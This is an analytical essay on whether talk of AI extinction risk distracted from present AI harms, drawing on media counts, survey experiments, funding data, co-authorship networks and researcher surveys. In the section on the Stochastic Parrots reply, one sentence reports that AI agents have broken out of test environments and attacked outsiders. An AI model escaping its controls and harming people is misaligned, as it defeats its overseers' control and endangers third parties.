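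Right-leaning American outlets also reported discrimination and toxic content more often than left-leaning ones, in 36.1% of their articles compared with 24.9%. But the right-leaning outlets were often complaining that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against people of colour. A high count for discrimination therefore does not show that the harms AI ethics researchers study were getting the coverage those researchers wanted.

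None of these figures covers Nature. Allaham and his colleagues excluded outlets rated "pro-science" from the 27-country count, and Ryazanov and his colleagues sampled general news sites with very high traffic. The counts are relevant to the editorial's complaint about public debate, but they do not measure how the journal divided its space or what its readers saw elsewhere in the scientific press.

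### Prominence and distortion

A count also gives the same weight to a headline and to a remark in the twentieth paragraph. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that dystopian depictions of AI far outweighed utopian ones, and cites a study of British headlines from early 2023 that found they were often sensational and focused on warnings. It also quotes Nicholas Diakopoulos, a co-author of both counts by Allaham's team, who deplored the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI. This is compatible with his own figures, since a few dramatic stories can make a stronger impression than many dull ones. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in which comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate impacts were common.

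Dramatic coverage can also distort what the people giving the warnings said. On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he never said this to the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he had said the situation was emotionally challenging for people who, like him, had built their careers and identities around being useful to society. He says he meant that he was reconsidering whether the direction of his work matched his values.

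Not all the evidence supports Bengio's denial. *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023), a Fortune article published the same day, quotes him as telling the BBC "You could say I feel lost", then adding that he had to keep going. If the quotation is accurate, Bengio did use the word, but tentatively, and the headline removed the hedge. His denial and the quotation cannot both be complete, and only a recording could show what he said.

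Pringle's article contains a distortion that is easier to check. It opens by saying that Bengio, Hinton and LeCun were warning the industry to slow down, but later reports that LeCun firmly rejected any delay. A reader who stopped after the opening would have thought the three agreed. These two examples come from one day's news and cannot show how common such errors were. The article also reported Bengio's proposals to register AI companies, audit them and give their staff ethical training, so the drama did not crowd out everything else.

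### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants came from a commercial survey panel, with samples balanced for ideology and gender.

The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth, the control group, read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the reading would differ in subject but not in tone.

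Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. The researchers realised that this question mixed up each outcome's likelihood with its seriousness, so in May they asked separately how likely it was within ten years and how great its impact would be if it happened. In June they used all three measures.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen at the same time. The next table shows how those ratings changed among people who had read about extinction, compared with the control group.

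| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

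A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. By convention, researchers treat a result as significant if its P-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so they adjusted the P-values upwards.

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the one from February is significant. If anything, that increase suggests that alarm about extinction also raised concern about nearer harms. The one decrease, in perceived impact in May, narrowly missed significance and is the best evidence for distraction in the three experiments. It did not recur in June with a larger group of Americans. Based on the unadjusted P-value of 0.45, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. That range allows for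 a small fall but, at least among Americans, excludes one as large as the fall in May.

Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones, though they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Emma Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That qualifier is apt because the experiments rule out little more than a simple psychological reflex.

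One limitation is that being asked about the immediate harms reminded every participant of them. In ordinary life, distraction often means that a subject never comes to mind, which can't happen when a survey names it. Another limitation is that by 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of news about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines and not of the whole debate.

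The results also cannot show what happened to budgets and laws. A participant can rate both kinds of risk 9 out of 10, whereas a foundation cannot spend the same dollar twice and a parliament has a limited number of sitting days. Few people make these choices, and they respond over months or years to lobbyists, advisers and one another. They could move money away from work on bias even if the public remained just as concerned about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in its review of the evidence, concluding that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happened to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

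### Money and policy

There are only rough indicators of whether talk of extinction distracted institutions, and most suggest it did not. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October 2023 after months of such talk, still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and the loss of jobs. In the second half of that year, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, electoral interference and workers' rights. Introducing a bill is easy, however, and President Trump later rescinded the order, as Allaham and colleagues note, so the order is evidence only of what officials had in mind in 2023.

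Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. A Lords committee added that catastrophic risks were less likely but that nobody could rule them out.

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is the clearest sign that talk of extinction did crowd out present harms. Of its four roundtables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That division is reasonable, since a country can regulate biased hiring software on its own but cannot contain a runaway AI built elsewhere. But a summit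 attracts ministers and publicity that routine processes do not, and most of that attention went to the more distant dangers.

Grants to AI ethics organisations grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, which raised the yearly amount from $114,000 to about $443,000. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years.

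These figures make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but they come from a handful of donors who already cared about AI ethics. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the warnings. The most informative figure would be the share of all spending on AI's risks that went to present harms, before and after the spring of 2023. Grants to AI ethics groups could have grown while that share fell, if money for AI safety grew faster.

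Google searches for AI ethics researchers and organisations also mostly held steady or rose after that spring, and several prominent critics of the extinction warnings gained Twitter followers faster than before. But critics can become better known for attacking talk of extinction without the public learning more about biased software. A general rise in interest in AI could also have hidden a loss of attention to present harms, just as the sixfold growth in news coverage could have.

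## How divided AI ethics and AI safety researchers are

The distraction argument assumes two groups of researchers who want different things. Their best-known members do disagree, mainly about which harms matter most. In August 2023 the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American that the real threat came from AI tools already on the market. Their examples included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft through management software. Someone in AI safety can agree that all of these harms are real and still rank them below a catastrophe nobody could recover from.

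The two groups also rely on different evidence. Ethics researchers can point to documented harms such as wrongful arrests, while safety researchers have no extinction caused by a machine to study. Bengio addressed this in an interview recorded in autumn 2023, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. He said humanity has no record of disappearing "that we can do statistics over", so people have to reason about scenarios and choose precautions they would not regret. He admitted that he could not simulate the risk as climate scientists simulate warming. Critics can fairly reply that a scenario nobody can test may reflect its author's assumptions more than any real risk.

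Safety and ethics researchers may explain the same failure differently. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe safety researchers as looking for a badly specified objective, and ethics researchers as looking at the institutions and past injustices behind a system. The hospital software that used past spending to measure patients' needs fits both descriptions. A safety researcher would notice that the software pursued the wrong measure, while an ethics researcher would also ask why hospitals had spent less on Black patients and who had approved the software without consulting them. Some engineers complain that calls for justice are hard to translate into changes to a model.

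Finally, they disagree about who should set the agenda. *AI Harms Are Already Here*, from the American research institute Data & Society, rejects the idea that the industry should choose the values that shape AI, and asks for government rules based on people's rights. Bengio also wants governments in charge, and told Obsolete that companies face a conflict of interest between profit and safety. The disagreement is therefore less about companies than about how much say the scientists, donors and campaigners who warn of extinction should have in what governments work on.

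### The reply to the pause letter

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic parrot" is their term for a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. On 31 March 2023 the four rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR. They wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems.

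They named three such harms, quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*: worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They also agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021. But they found these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine.

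Mitchell also said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's account of AI benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The point about responsibility is sound, but accepting it does not require dismissing the risk of extinction. A company is responsible for releasing a dangerous system whether the danger is bias or loss of control, and signatories of the pause letter also wanted developers to be liable. The four had a weaker case for treating powerful AI as imaginary. AI agents have since broken out of test environments and attacked outsiders, though the companies that built them remain responsible, as the four insisted.

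### Bengio on the false choice

Bengio thinks nobody has to choose between the two concerns. His interviewer, Garrison Lovely, summarized his position with the phrase "false choice", while Bengio's own phrases were "a false argument" and "a sad division". As in his FAQ, he drew a parallel with climate change. He also said the two concerns share a cause, the concentration of power, which lies behind many present harms and could get worse as AI becomes more capable. He had himself spent eight years working with social scientists and philosophers on the ethics and social effects of AI, and he described his fear of extinction as a continuation of that work.

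But Bengio does not say how to divide a limited budget between bias and loss of control. He also called the distraction argument "not an honest argument", which is unfair to people who had documented present harms for years before 2023.

Some critics of present-day AI took a similar view to his. In 2023, Gebru and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, signed a statement against AI harms. VentureBeat reported that Nelson then quoted a policy working group that thought present harms and uncertain future dangers both "warrant urgent attention".

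### Who writes with whom

Prominent people may be more divided than their colleagues. Roytburg and Miller looked for a division among researchers more broadly by studying who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and the ethics and security of AI. They kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

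A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. Authors were labelled the same way, based on all their papers combined.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

The network contains only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and a link joins any two who have co-written a paper. Roytburg and Miller calculated the network's homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group.

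A network of six authors shows how this works. Ana, Ben and Chloe work mainly on safety, and Dev, Eva and Femi mainly on ethics. Ana, Ben and Chloe have all written with one another, which makes three links. Dev has written with Eva, and Eva with Femi, which makes two more. Chloe and Dev have also written a paper together. Five of the six links stay inside a group, so

homophily = 5 / 6 ≈ 83%.

Three of the safety authors' four links are with other safety authors, or 75%. Two of the ethics authors' three links are with other ethics authors, or 67%. Both figures are lower than the overall 83% because the one link between the groups, between Chloe and Dev, is included in each group's count but only once in the total.

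The proportions in the real network are almost the same, at 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If the labels had nothing to do with who works together, only about half the links would fall within a group, given two groups of similar size. Researchers therefore tend to write with others who work on the same subjects.

### How clean the division is

Most authors in the network are mixed, however, and the result depends heavily on how they are counted. Suppose that Chloe and Dev's paper contains only safety keywords. Dev, whose other work is on ethics, then counts as mixed. If he is excluded, all four remaining links are within a group and homophily is 100%. If he is counted as a third group, four of the six links are within a group and homophily is 67%, even though the co-authorships are the same.

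Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated mixed authors, but their definitions rule out some possibilities. A pure safety author has never used an ethics keyword and a pure ethics author has never used a safety keyword, so the two cannot have written a paper together, and a count of pure authors alone would have given 100% rather than 83.1%. The three published percentages also fit together exactly as they would in a count with only two groups. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned at least some mixed authors to one side or the other. If so, the 83.1% includes many people who have published on both subjects, not just people "exclusively focused" on one, as they put it.

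The method also creates some homophily itself, because two people who write a safety paper together both gain safety keywords from it, which makes them more likely to get the same label. The division between safety and ethics keywords is also debatable. The safety list includes "jailbreaking", "human feedback" and "explainability", so a paper on stopping a chatbot from producing insults can count as safety even if it has nothing to do with extinction. "AI transparency" is on the safety list, while "transparency" is on the ethics list.

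The paper's abstract adds that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, which suggests that the link between them is fragile. The detailed results give a similar figure for authors, with the best-connected 5% appearing on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect the whole network, regardless of how it is divided into safety and ethics.

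The distances between researchers show a similar division. A chain of at most five co-author links connects 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% under random labels. The share is even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%, so ethics researchers are scattered among themselves as well as separate from safety researchers.

Co-authorship is a poor guide to opinion. Researchers choose co-authors who share their methods, departments and funding, so a lack of joint papers does not show that two groups disagree. Co-authors may also hold opposite views of extinction. Roytburg and Miller left out journals, preprints and company reports. They also did not measure homophily between two other branches of AI research, so it is hard to tell whether 83% is unusual.

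### What AI researchers believe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey with detailed questions about extinction. It was published in a journal in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to reply.

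Each participant answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also estimated the chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
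| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 16.2% to the question in the first row, so a minority must have given very high numbers.

These answers are not reliable forecasts. Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet it received the higher median. Different people answered the two questions, but the wording evidently affected the answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics including the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the questions themselves promote the idea of an existential threat. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing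 Fund, which both have a strong interest in that threat, paid for the survey. However, committed safety researchers did not produce the result, since only 10.3% of participants said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs, and the median was also 5% among those who had hardly thought about it.

Surveys that ask about a broader range of worries rank other subjects above extinction. In summer 2024 a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for the report *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Karanam, a member of the team, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this threat was not their main worry. Tech Brew (2025) lists the top concerns as misinformation (77%), the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). Grace, who runs the competing survey, puts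 the UCL survey's response rate at 4%. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

More recently, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey of 272 experts, conducted over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. When asked which three of 24 risks most concerned them over the next five years, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power and 22.1% disinformation. Each risk would have received 12.5% if the experts had chosen at random, so no single danger dominated. On a five-point scale of expected severity, false information scored 3.44 and dangerous AI capabilities 3.49. The panel was not a random sample, and the survey set its threshold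 for a catastrophe far below extinction, at levels such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

Totals like these would still be possible if half the panel cared only about present harms and the other half only about catastrophes. The 2023 survey allows a better test, because Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people about eleven scenarios for the next thirty years. Of these, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of worsening inequality. The two percentages add up to 144%, so at least 44% must have thought both deserved that much concern.

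More than 30% thought that AI with wrongly set goals causing a catastrophe, which is closer to what Hinton and Bengio fear, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Since 86% felt that way about false information, at most 14% could have worried about wrongly set goals but not false information. More than half of those worried about wrongly set goals must therefore have worried about both. When the researchers ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, unjust bias came sixth and the catastrophe from wrongly set goals seventh.

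AI researchers disagree about extinction. In the same survey, 55% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A 2022 survey of language researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, found that 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. Most researchers still wanted more work on risk. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined such research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks. The examples shown to half of the participants also included bias, which made no difference to their answers. That would be surprising if most of them had taken sides between ethics and safety.
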